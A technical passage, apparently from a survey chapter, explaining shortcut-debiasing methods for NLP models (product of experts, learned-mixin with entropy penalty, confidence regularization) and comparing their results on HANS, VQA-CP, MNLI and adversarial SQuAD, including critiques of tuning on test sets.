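The vector h is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its class scores, and v is a learned vector of the same length. (Clark and colleagues call this vector w, but they also use w for the weight of the entropy penalty.) The product v · h can be any number. Softplus turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.007, so the gate can come very close to zero but never becomes negative.

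Multiplying log b by g raises each bias-only probability to the power g. At g = 1 the method is the product of experts, and at g = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy training. A gate above 1 makes the bias-only prediction more confident.

The softplus function keeps the gate positive. A negative gate would reverse the bias-only prediction, making the class favored by the shortcut the least likely. The main model would then have to rely on the shortcut even more than the baseline does to get the right combined prediction.

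Training adjusts v together with the main model's other parameters, using the same loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate is

∂L/∂g = Σ_k p̂_k log b_k − log b_y

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gate is the bias-only model's average log-probability across the classes, weighted by the combined prediction, minus its log-probability for the correct label. Gradient descent therefore raises the gate when the bias-only model gives the correct label a log-probability above this average, and lowers it when that log-probability is below the average.

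With b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a uniform main model and a gate of 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gate is −0.29 if class 1 is correct and +2.60 if another class is. When the shortcut holds in nine examples out of ten, these slopes average to zero and the gate stays at 1. If the shortcut holds less often, the gate falls. Because the gate depends on h, it can settle at different values for different kinds of examples if the hidden layer distinguishes them.

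This is what happened on Dependent. The gate was 0.00 where the first token was random and averaged 1.91 where it was informative. A value above 1 makes sense, because b gives the named class only about 0.79 when it should give 0.9. Raising b to the power 1.45 would correct this exactly, so the trained gate overcorrected somewhat.

On the examples with random tokens, the main model now gave the named class an average probability of 34.5%, close to the neutral 33%. The difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 13 points to 2.

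### Why the gate can close

The shortcut can affect the combined prediction through b or through the main model. If the main model multiplies its probabilities by b raised to the power c and the gate falls by c, the two changes cancel, leaving p̂ and the cross-entropy unchanged. A gate of 1 with a main model that ignores the shortcut can therefore have the same loss as a gate of 0 with a main model that has fully learned it.

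The main model can make this change because its input includes the shortcut. It is also usually more flexible than the bias-only model, so it may fit the shortcut more closely, which would favor a closed gate. Once the gate is closed, the method is ordinary training, and the main model is no more robust than the baseline. Clark and colleagues saw this happen, most clearly in question answering.

For the same reason, the guarantee for the optimum P(y | x) / b no longer holds once the gate is added, as Xiong and colleagues note. The main model's best prediction becomes proportional to P(y | x) / b^g(x), so each value of the gate gives a different target. The loss alone does not determine which target training will reach.

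### The entropy penalty

To keep the gate open, Clark and colleagues add a term to each example's loss:

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H(z) = −Σ_k z_k log z_k

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For three classes, it ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log 3 ≈ 1.10, when the classes are equally likely. The weight w is a hyperparameter set before training. With the penalty, the method is called learned-mixin +H.

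For a bias-only prediction of b = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the entropy falls as the gate opens:

| Gate | Gated bias distribution | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.31 |

Opening the gate from 0 to 1 lowers the entropy by only 0.07, while going from 1 to 5 lowers it by another 0.72. The penalty keeps falling as the gate grows, so it doesn't favor a gate of 1 or any other particular value, and only the cross-entropy limits how large the gate gets. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms. In this example, opening the gate from 0 to 5 lowers the penalty by 0.02 when w is 0.03 and by 1.58 when w is 2.

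The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so a sharp bias distribution lowers it equally whether the shortcut points to the right class or a wrong one. A large w can therefore push the gate too high as well as keep it from closing. Suppose the shortcut is the only evidence, the bias-only model's prediction b matches the true label frequencies of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the penalty has pushed the gate to 5. The best main model is then proportional to 1 / b⁴, which gives (0.02, 0.16, 0.82), so when used alone it predicts the class that the shortcut makes least likely.

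A main model like this has learned to reverse the shortcut instead of ignoring it. It will do well on test data where the shortcut usually points to a wrong answer, and badly where the shortcut is uninformative or still correct. This matters for the benchmark where the learned-mixin was most successful.

Later work reused the gate for other shortcuts. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) applied the gate and the entropy penalty to a RoBERTa toxic-text classifier. *Look to the Right* (2022) used the gate on question-answering models that rely on an answer's position relative to words from the question.

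### Visual question answering with shifted answers

VQA-CP v2, the visual question answering dataset from the previous section, divides the examples in VQA v2 differently between training and test. The questions are sorted into 65 types by their opening words, such as "What color is". Examples with the same question type and answer form a group, and each whole group goes into either training or test. For questions that start with "What sport", for instance, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test.

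Clark and colleagues' bias-only model predicts the answer from the question type alone. Their main model, a standard system called BottomUpTopDown, scores each possible answer separately, so they applied the gate to each answer as a two-class problem. They added a small learned amount to the bias-only probabilities because some answers never occur with a given question type, which would make log b undefined.

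The baseline scored 39.18% on the test and the product of experts 39.93%. The learned-mixin reached 48.69%, and the entropy penalty raised this to 52.05%. Reweighting scored 40.06%, and two earlier methods based on adversarial removal scored 41.17% and 42.33%.

The gate seems to have been larger for question types on which the bias-only model was more reliable. On the test data, its value had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Individual training examples show the same pattern. For "How many" questions, the bias-only model's top answer is "2". The gate was 5.61 on "How many animals?", where that answer was correct, and 0.17 on "How many birds?", where the correct answer was 17.

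With the penalty, the gate rose even on examples where the bias-only model was wrong. On the question about birds, it rose from 0.17 to 1.95. The top answer for "What kind of" questions is "pizza", yet on a picture of seagulls the gate rose from 0.00 to 1.89. These few examples were chosen as illustrations, but they are what we would expect from a penalty that ignores the correct label.

### Choosing the penalty weight on the test set

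The best value of w varied by a factor of 400 between datasets. Clark and colleagues used 0.005 on Excluder and Dependent, 0.01 on Indicator, 0.03 on HANS, 0.2 and 0.4 on two versions of the question-answering set TriviaQA, 0.36 on VQA-CP and 2.0 on adversarial SQuAD. They chose each value by the model's score on the out-of-distribution test set.

Choosing w on the test set conflicts with the method's premise that developers have no examples from the test distribution. Clark and colleagues called this "an important caveat" but argued that it was still worth showing how much the penalty could matter. They would have preferred a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one, and earlier work on VQA-CP had also selected models on the test set. The problem does not affect their results for the product of experts or the plain learned-mixin, since neither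 has a w to choose and they did no other tuning of the main models.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, argued that the problem went beyond one method. VQA-CP has no official development set, and almost all published work on it selected models on the test set. Many methods also relied on how the dataset's creators had built it. For a given question type, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, so a model can gain accuracy by reversing the training frequencies. The learned-mixin's bias-only model takes as input the same question types the creators used to make the split.

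To show how much this could be worth, Teney and colleagues built a program that never looks at the image. It identifies the question type and picks a random answer, with probabilities proportional to the inverse of the training frequencies. They compared its test accuracy with published methods for each type of answer:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
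| Learned-mixin | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |
| Inverted random answers | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |

The random program beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. Most of the learned-mixin's improvement over the baseline came from yes/no questions, and most of the penalty's further improvement came from number questions. The remaining questions have so many possible answers that reversing the frequencies helps little, and on these the full method gained only about 3 points over Teney and colleagues' baseline.

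These figures could mean that the learned-mixin merely reverses the shortcut, but removing a strong preference for a common answer would also help most on questions with few possible answers. The overall score is consistent with both explanations, and choosing w to maximise that score could easily lead to reversal.

Accuracy on in-distribution data would help to separate them, because a model that reverses the shortcut should do badly there. Researchers usually measured it by retraining the model on VQA v2. Teney and colleagues objected that this tests a different copy of the model, trained on data with more balanced answers, where reversal has less effect. Even with this retraining, the penalty lowered the learned-mixin's accuracy on VQA v2 from 63.26% to 56.35%.

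They recommended that researchers set aside 8,000 of the VQA-CP training examples, test the same trained model on both distributions, and concentrate on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. They tried this kind of check on a simple method of their own, which penalises the model for giving the correct answer when it sees the wrong image. At the penalty strength with the best overall test score, the method reached 55.37%, higher than the learned-mixin's result, but its in-distribution accuracy fell from 64.73% to 54.24%.

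### Alternatives to tuning on the test set

Held-out in-distribution data is a poor substitute for the test set when choosing w. The penalty lowered in-distribution scores in every experiment for which Clark and colleagues reported them, so a developer who chose w by in-distribution accuracy would tend to set it to zero.

In their 2020 follow-up, Clark and colleagues set aside 40,000 VQA-CP test examples as a development set and tested on the rest. They applied the learned-mixin and its penalty to LXMERT, a stronger model pretrained on images with captions, and chose a w of 0.24 using the development set. Test accuracy rose from 57.65% to 70.32%, about the same gain as in 2019, so fitting w to particular test questions probably contributed little to the earlier result.

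The development set still came from the same distribution as the test set, however, so it showed which way the answer frequencies had shifted. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that this was less than ideal. They also held out 40,000 training examples to measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining. Accuracy on these examples fell from 76.95% to 70.78%, which is a cleaner estimate of how much the method lowers in-distribution accuracy than the results on VQA v2.

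Another option is to reuse an earlier value. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, had no development sets for their out-of-distribution tests, so they kept the default w, 0.03 for MNLI. In their experiments, the learned-mixin had lower average scores than the plain product of experts on both HANS and FEVER-Symmetric. The default also depended on test data, since Clark and colleagues had originally chosen 0.03 on HANS.

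Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularization, which has no such weight. They first train a teacher model in the ordinary way. They then raise its predicted probabilities to the power 1 − b_y, where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, and rescale them to sum to one. The main model is trained to match these rescaled probabilities. If the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and b_y is 0.9, the new target is about (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The main model still learns from this bias-aligned example, but toward a much less confident target.

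In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) came closest to using the development set that Clark and colleagues had wanted, one with a shift related but not identical to that of the final test. They trained BERT on SQuAD and addressed six shortcuts one at a time. They chose w for one shortcut, the tendency to pick answers close to words from the question, using F1 on a separate dataset, AdversarialQA. They kept the same w for the other five and tested all the models on AdversarialQA and two further question-answering datasets.

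Mikula and colleagues got their best results with a w of 0.4, compared with 2.0 in Clark and colleagues' SQuAD experiments. Part of the difference comes from the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues used a simple word-overlap score, whereas Mikula and colleagues trained a BERT model that was often almost certain of its answer, and they also had to scale down its probabilities.

The tuned settings transferred poorly to other shortcuts. For the shortcut used in tuning, the learned-mixin lowered average F1 on the three datasets by 1.3 points relative to the baseline. For the other five, it lowered average F1 by 3.6 to 8.2 points. Confidence regularization raised F1 by 2.3 points on average over all six, although it too needed a tuned scale for the bias-only probabilities.

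The learned-mixin may have removed the shortcuts even though F1 was lower on the other datasets. On average, it reduced the accuracy gap between examples with and without the targeted shortcut more than the other methods did. Mikula and colleagues also found that models trained on other question-answering datasets relied on many of the same shortcuts, so a model that stops using one may lose accuracy on those datasets too. Each result comes from a single training run, and most of the F1 loss occurred on NaturalQuestions.

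## Results on natural language inference and HANS

The learned-mixin's gate raised accuracy by more than nine points on visual question answering but did very little for BERT on HANS, which tests whether models trained on MNLI rely on the word-overlap shortcut. The plain product of experts did better on HANS, and reweighting did slightly better still. The overall scores don't show the large differences in how the methods handle pairs where the shortcut works and pairs where it fails.

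### Bias-only models for word overlap

Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier over five features of each MNLI pair. The first two are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words appear in it. The third is the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The last two are the average and maximum distance between the words of one sentence and their closest matches in the other. They computed these distances from pretrained word vectors, so near-synonyms count as partial overlap.

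Word overlap helps separate entailment from neutral and contradiction, but does little to distinguish those two from each other. Clark and colleagues therefore forced the bias-only model to give them equal probabilities. The combined prediction divides probability between the two labels exactly as the main model does, so the main model has to learn that distinction itself.

They also weighted the training examples so that entailment and non-entailment counted equally, because two thirds of MNLI's labels are non-entailment and the classifier would otherwise have learned that imbalance. As a side effect, when the overlap features carry no information, a well-fitted bias-only model outputs (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with entailment first, instead of a uniform distribution. If the pair contains no other evidence either, the optimum P(y | x) / b from earlier gives the main model a target of (0.2, 0.4,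 0.4), which favors the two non-entailment labels.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a small nonlinear network with similar features, plus one that records whether the hypothesis is a complete branch of the premise's parse tree, which is the constituent heuristic in HANS. Neither group trained on HANS examples, but both chose features that closely follow its heuristics, so the results below reflect unusually detailed knowledge of the shortcut.

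### Accuracy on each label

Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with each method and averaged the results over eight runs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two middle columns average their scores over HANS's three heuristics:

| Training method | HANS, all pairs | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.40 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 84.24 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 83.54 |
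| Product of experts | 67.92 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 82.97 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.00 | 98.1 | 29.9 | 84.29 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.15 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 83.97 |

The product of experts gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MNLI. Reweighting gained more on HANS and lost less on MNLI. The learned-mixin, which adds a gate to the product, gained only 1.6 points on HANS, and it stayed below the plain product even with a penalty weight chosen on HANS. A nearly closed gate would explain why the learned-mixin's scores on both datasets were close to the baseline's, but Clark and colleagues do not report gate values for this test.

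The product of experts raised accuracy by 45 points on non-entailed pairs and lowered it by 34 points on entailed pairs. For the lexical-overlap heuristic, the loss was larger than the gain. BERT trained with the product of experts got 53.67% of the entailed pairs and 81.34% of the non-entailed pairs right, an average of 67.5%, compared with 72.7% for the baseline, so the overall improvement came entirely from the other two heuristics.

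A main model that ignores word overlap has to recognise entailment from the meaning of the sentences, so it is likely to misclassify some entailed pairs. The weighted bias-only model also shifts predictions towards non-entailment, which may add to these errors.

Clark and colleagues also tested the recurrent network from their planted-shortcut experiments. The product of experts raised its HANS accuracy only from 50.58% to 53.69% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 78.73% to 76.63%. On HANS, accuracy fell from 98% to 75% on entailed pairs and rose from 3% to 32% on non-entailed pairs. A model that answered "entailment" at random on 71% of all pairs would score 71% on entailed pairs and 29% on non-entailed pairs. The network had mostly learned to answer "entailment" less often, and was barely better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs.

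### F1 scores with DRiFt

He and colleagues report their HANS results as an F1 score for each label, so their scores are not comparable with the accuracies above. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For non-entailment, precision is the share of the model's "non-entailment" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of non-entailed pairs that the model identifies. A model that always answers "entailment" gets an F1 of 66.7 on entailment and 0 on non-entailment.

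The hand-crafted bias-only model uses the words that the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, a measure of overlap, the presence of negation and the difference in length. On HANS, it answers "entailment" for every pair, so it captures the shortcut very well. The bag-of-words model is the one described earlier, which ignores word order. With BERT as the main model, the results were:

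| Training method | Lexical overlap, F1 | Subsequence, F1 | Constituent, F1 | MNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 84.5 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis-only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 84.3 |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 82.1 |
| DRiFt, hand-crafted | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 81.7 |

The F1 columns are for non-entailment. With the hand-crafted model, F1 on entailment also rose, from 67.2, 66.7 and 68.1 on the three heuristics to 77.4, 71.2 and 75.8. F1 can rise even when recall falls, if precision improves enough, so these gains don't rule out lower recall on entailed pairs. MNLI accuracy fell by 2.8 points, about twice the drop that Clark and colleagues found.

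He et al. also tried deleting every training example that the hand-crafted model classified correctly. BERT's F1 on non-entailment was about 66 for all three heuristics, but its F1 on entailment was 10 or lower. It had learned to answer "non-entailment" almost every time, the reverse of the original shortcut. Its MNLI accuracy was 51.7%.

DRiFt lowered MNLI accuracy much more for weaker main models. With the hand-crafted bias-only model, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 68.9% for a recurrent network called ESIM, and from 72.2% to 58.8% for a model that only compares individual words across the two sentences. The second model is essentially a bag-of-words model itself, as He and colleagues point out, so it has little left to learn once the bias-only model has accounted for the words.

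The gains on HANS did not carry over well to a different test of the same shortcuts. Earlier researchers made "stress tests" by appending phrases such as "and true is true", which lowers the word overlap, or "and false is not true", which adds a negation. Both mislead a biased model on entailed pairs. BERT's F1 on entailment was 19.2 with the overlap phrase and 2.4 with the negation phrase. DRiFt with the hand-crafted model changed these scores to 15.0 and 4.3, even though that model measures both overlap and negation directly. He and colleagues suggest that the odd phrases also make the sentences unlike the training data, a problem that removing a shortcut cannot fix.

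### End-to-end training and the hard subsets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the bias-only and main models together and report means and standard deviations over four runs on HANS. With the product of experts, BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 61.88% (± 1.9) to 66.31% (± 0.6), while its MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.51% to 84.19%. Debiased focal loss reached 69.26% on HANS and 83.95% on MNLI. When they chose the loss's power γ on HANS, as Clark and colleagues had done with the entropy penalty, HANS accuracy reached 71.95%, but MNLI accuracy fell to 82.76%.

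The product of experts has an overall HANS score close to that of Clark and colleagues' version, but it behaves very differently. Its accuracy on entailed pairs fell by only about 2 points, to 96%, and its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose by 11 points, to 37%. It still answered "entailment" for most pairs. The two versions differ in their features, label weighting and whether they freeze the bias-only model, and no experiment tests which of these differences might explain the behavior.

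For the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI, which contain the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias-only model that sees only the hypothesis. InferSent in the table below is an older system that encodes each sentence separately with a recurrent network. The MNLI rows use the mismatched development set:

| Main model and test set | Baseline | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
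|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 90.53 | 90.11 | 89.57 |
| BERT, SNLI hard | 80.53 | 82.15 | 83.01 |
| BERT, MNLI | 84.53 | 84.85 | 84.85 |
| BERT, MNLI hard | 77.55 | 79.23 | 78.92 |
| InferSent, SNLI | 84.24 | 80.35 | 73.54 |
| InferSent, SNLI hard | 68.91 | 73.69 | 73.05 |

BERT improved slightly on the hard subsets and lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary tests. Product-of-experts training also gained 1.1 points on the official hard test set for mismatched MNLI. BERT probably did not improve by reversing the shortcut, since its accuracy on the ordinary tests barely changed. Reversal could raise accuracy on the hard subsets because the shortcut points to a wrong label on many of those examples.

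InferSent gained more accuracy on hard SNLI but lost more on ordinary SNLI. Debiased focal loss made its accuracy almost the same on both, raising it by 4 points on the hard examples and lowering it by nearly 11 on the whole test. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the model got worse on the easy examples.

In the same paper, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested whether the methods helped on twelve inference datasets from other sources. The product of experts scored higher than the baseline on ten of them and slightly lower on the two MNLI sets, whose shortcuts resemble SNLI's. Eight of the ten gains were below one point. The largest was on SciTail, a set of science questions recast as inference pairs, where accuracy rose from 67.64% to 71.40%.

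For these transfer tests, they multiplied the bias-only log-probabilities by a fixed weight, which they tuned separately on each target dataset's development examples because, they argue, the datasets share SNLI's bias to different degrees. The baseline had no such weight to tune, so part of a half-point gain could come from the tuning alone. On SciTail, where BERT gained the most, the product of experts scored about one point below the baseline when InferSent was the main model, with similar tuning.

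### Several shortcuts at once

Training against one shortcut seems to do little about another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI against the hypothesis-only model, the overlap model and both together:

| Bias-only models in the product | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis-only | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Word overlap | 84.55 | 77.90 | 66.31 |
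| Both | 84.39 | 78.61 | 68.04 |

Training BERT against the hypothesis-only model left HANS accuracy at about the baseline level, since the 1.5-point difference is within the variation between baseline runs. Training against both bias-only models improved BERT on both tests. HANS accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with the overlap model alone, but this extra gain is uncertain given four runs and standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6.

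The DRiFt results are harder to interpret. Training against a hypothesis-only model raised F1 on non-entailment from 7.8 to 79.8 for lexical overlap, although that model never sees the premise and so cannot measure overlap. He et al. cite the lower scores on the other two heuristics as evidence that the bias-only model should match the shortcut, but this doesn't explain why the hypothesis-only model helped at all. DRiFt's longer training may be part of the reason.

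*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that the effect of product-of-experts training on HANS accuracy depended on the bias-only model. With a hypothesis-only model, accuracy was 63.8%, the same as the baseline. With an overlap model, it rose to 71.0%, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.4% on SNLI's hard subset and from 73.9% to 70.1% on a set of MNLI pairs that contradict common word cues.

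A third bias-only model in the same experiments predicts the label from the lengths of the two sentences. Multiplying in all three lowered HANS accuracy to 61.5%, below the baseline, and MNLI accuracy from 83.5% to 81.2%. The length model seems to be the main problem, since using it alone lowered HANS accuracy to 59.5% and MNLI accuracy to 80.9%, even though it was only about 6 points more accurate than always choosing the most common label. A hypothesis-only model can also detect the length of the hypothesis, so the product may count that cue twice.

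Combining three main models, each trained with reweighting against one shortcut, worked better. Together they scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI. This requires running all three at test time, and some of the gain may come from combining several models, which often improves accuracy however they were trained.

These experiments also cast doubt on the transfer results. Without tuning for each target, the product of experts lowered the average score on four general inference datasets from 58.0 to 56.6 with the overlap model and to 55.9 with all three models. With tuning, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found gains for BERT on datasets that included two of these four, SICK and SciTail.

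### Variation between runs

Two BERT models with nearly the same MNLI accuracy can have very different HANS scores. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs on HANS and suspected that combining two models increased it. But across four runs by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the overall score varied less for the product of experts than for the baseline. On the non-entailed pairs of a single heuristic, though, the standard deviation reached 5.8 points for the baseline and 8.0 for the product of experts.

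Differences between research groups can be even larger. Clark and colleagues' baseline got 49% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right. The F1 scores that He and colleagues report for the same heuristic imply that their baseline got only about 4% right, though both groups fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI. He and colleagues' large F1 gains are therefore partly due to their baseline's very low score.

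The ranking of methods also changes between papers. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* reused the bias-only predictions from Clark and colleagues' overlap model, so only the training of the main model differed. Reweighting again scored 69.2% on HANS, but the product of experts beat it with 71.0%, compared with 67.92% previously. Differences of one or two points on HANS are too small to show that either method is better.

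The improvement over the baseline is more certain. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, the product of experts gained 4.4 points, more than four times the standard error of that gain.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, ran the product of experts again as a comparison for their own method, which mixes the internal representations of bias-aligned examples with those of bias-conflicting examples that have the same label. They trained BERT with five random seeds on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, a dataset that asks whether two questions have the same meaning. The out-of-distribution tests were HANS for MNLI, FEVER-Symmetric for FEVER and, for QQP, a set of pairs with high word overlap called PAWS:

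| Test | Baseline | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 84.9 | 83.8 |
| MNLI, out-of-distribution | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| FEVER, in-distribution | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| FEVER, out-of-distribution | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| QQP, in-distribution | 90.2 | 89.1 |
| QQP, out-of-distribution | 33.8 | 51.3 |

The gain on HANS is slightly larger than in 2019. Four groups measured the accuracy of BERT with an overlap model or reran the method on HANS. In their results, the product of experts gained 4.4 to 7.3 points on HANS and lost 0.3 to 1.3 points on MNLI, so a gain of about this size replicates well. On stress tests for MNLI, however, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.9%, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the improvement doesn't extend to every test of the shortcut.

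Newer methods did somewhat better. Korakakis and colleagues compared nine earlier methods, and the product of experts had the lowest accuracy on HANS. The others ranged from 69.9% to 72.5%, including confidence regularization, which reached 71.9% and lost only 0.2 points on MNLI. Their own method reached 75.6%, though they have an interest in its success. Most of the older methods are within a few points of each other, with standard deviations of up to 1.8.

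Some recent comparisons reuse earlier results for the product of experts. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 68.5% on HANS and 80.7% on MNLI, figures copied from an earlier paper. The MNLI figure is 3.8 points below the paper's baseline of 84.5%, a loss about three times the largest in the direct comparisons with BERT. Differences in training setup could easily account for that, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much MNLI accuracy the method loses.

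Mathew's April 2026 paper tests the different weighting rule described earlier, although its title suggests a replication. Mathew trained a small model called ELECTRA on SNLI. Its accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, and its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The experiments include neither HANS nor the hard subset. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.80%, and labels its test of different weighting strengths as simulated. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether the product of experts works.

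Larger pretrained models reduce the problem without any debiasing. In experiments by Korakakis and colleagues, a larger version of BERT with ordinary training scored 73.8% on HANS, better than the smaller BERT trained with the product of experts. The three-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model from 2019, scored 78.9%. Scale did not remove the shortcut, since linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS and the new method raised T5's score to 84.5%. The experiments did not test the product of experts on these larger models, so it is unclear how much it would improve their scores.

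More recent language models also learn shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three open models (Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 1B) on MNLI, FEVER and two other datasets with natural shortcuts. For every dataset, all three models were more accurate on bias-aligned examples than on bias-conflicting ones, measured on validation sets with equal numbers of examples from each group.

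Sun and Troitskii then reduced this gap without retraining. They split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components and removed the smallest ones. This shrank the gap by 23% to 68%, depending on the model and dataset, with the smallest reduction for Gemma on MNLI. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

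These percentages measure how much of the gap disappeared, not how large it was, so they cannot be used to rank the newer models against BERT. The three models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Still, the experiments indicate that a language model trained on vast amounts of text can learn the same kind of shortcut during fine-tuning on MNLI or FEVER.

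## Results on adversarial SQuAD, TriviaQA and FEVER

On HANS, the plain product of experts beat the learned-mixin with or without its entropy penalty. On adversarial SQuAD and TriviaQA, in the same paper, the learned-mixin with the penalty did much better than the plain product. In later tests on FEVER, the plain product again did better.

### Choosing the start and end of an answer

An extractive question-answering model marks an answer by choosing its first and last tokens, where a token is a word or punctuation mark. Each choice is a classification over all the tokens in the passage. Clark and colleagues therefore built one bias-only model for the start and one for the end, and combined each with the main model's distribution for the same position:

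p̂_start = softmax(log p_start + log b_start)

p̂_end = softmax(log p_end + log b_end)

The learned-mixin computed its gate from a summary of the question and passage. The main model was an updated version of BiDAF, a recurrent network that matches question words to passage words.

The bias-only model for SQuAD scores each sentence by its TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) similarity to the question. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that occur often in a text but appear in few texts overall, so a shared "quarterback" counts for far more than a shared "the". Every token in a sentence gets the same score, so the model can favor a sentence but cannot pick out the answer within it.

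A second, filtered version of the scorer ignores numbers and pronouns. Clark and colleagues chose this filter because the distracting sentences in adversarial SQuAD never repeat a number or pronoun from the question. In the Super Bowl example, the question contains 38 and XXXIII, while the distractor contains 37 and XXXIV. If the scorer ignores numbers, training still encourages the main model to match them, which separates the real answer sentence from the distractor. The filter relies on knowledge of how Jia and Liang wrote the distractors.

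### F1 on adversarial SQuAD

The table gives F1 with each scorer. AddSent uses the most damaging distractor for each question and AddOneSent a random one:

| Training method | AddSent, filtered | AddOneSent, filtered | SQuAD, filtered | AddSent, unfiltered | SQuAD, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.54 | 53.91 | 80.61 | 42.54 | 80.61 |
| Reweighting | 41.55 | 53.06 | 80.59 | 42.74 | 80.51 |
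| Product of experts | 47.17 | 57.74 | 78.63 | 44.41 | 78.22 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.25 | 53.51 | 80.39 | 42.00 | 80.46 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 51.84 | 60.66 | 75.94 | 48.30 | 74.14 |

With the filtered scorer, the full method gained 9.3 points on AddSent and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD. Without the filter, it gained 5.8 and lost 6.5, so more than a third of the gain on AddSent depended on knowing how the test was made. The product of experts gained 4.6 points on AddSent with the filter and 1.9 without it. Jia and Liang's AddSent test has only 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, and the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance.

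Changes to the main model mattered about as much as the training method. In Jia and Liang's experiments, the original BiDAF scored 45.7 on AddOneSent, 8 points below the updated version's baseline. Crowd workers scored 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent, far above any of these models.

### The gate on question answering

Without the penalty, the learned-mixin scored almost the same as the baseline because its gate was close to zero. On AddSent with the filtered scorer, the gate averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

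Suppose a passage has five sentences of 25 tokens each, and the scorer gives one sentence a total probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. Each token in the favored sentence then has a probability of 0.024, and every other token has 0.004, a ratio of 6 to 1. A gate of 0.13 reduces this ratio to about 1.3 to 1, which barely affects the combined prediction, while a gate of 5.16 raises it to more than 10,000 to 1.

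Clark and colleagues attribute the high values to the weakness of the scorer. Even if a large gate rules out every sentence except the one the scorer favors, the main model still has to find the answer within that sentence. When the answer is in a different sentence, the main model must score that sentence highly enough to outweigh the gated scorer. It could do this by learning to avoid sentences that resemble the question. That would help on AddSent, because the distractor resembles the question, but hurt on ordinary SQuAD.

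The scores fit that explanation, but also fit a main model that had merely stopped using a helpful cue. The penalty weight of 2.0, the largest that Clark and colleagues used, makes some reversal of the shortcut more likely.

The same example shows why reweighting had no effect. Reweighting weights each example by one minus the bias-only probability of the correct token, which is 0.976 if the answer is in the favored sentence and 0.996 if it isn't. With weights this close to equal, reweighting is almost the same as ordinary training. The product of experts depends on the ratio between the probabilities, so it still works when all of them are small.

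### BERT on adversarial SQuAD

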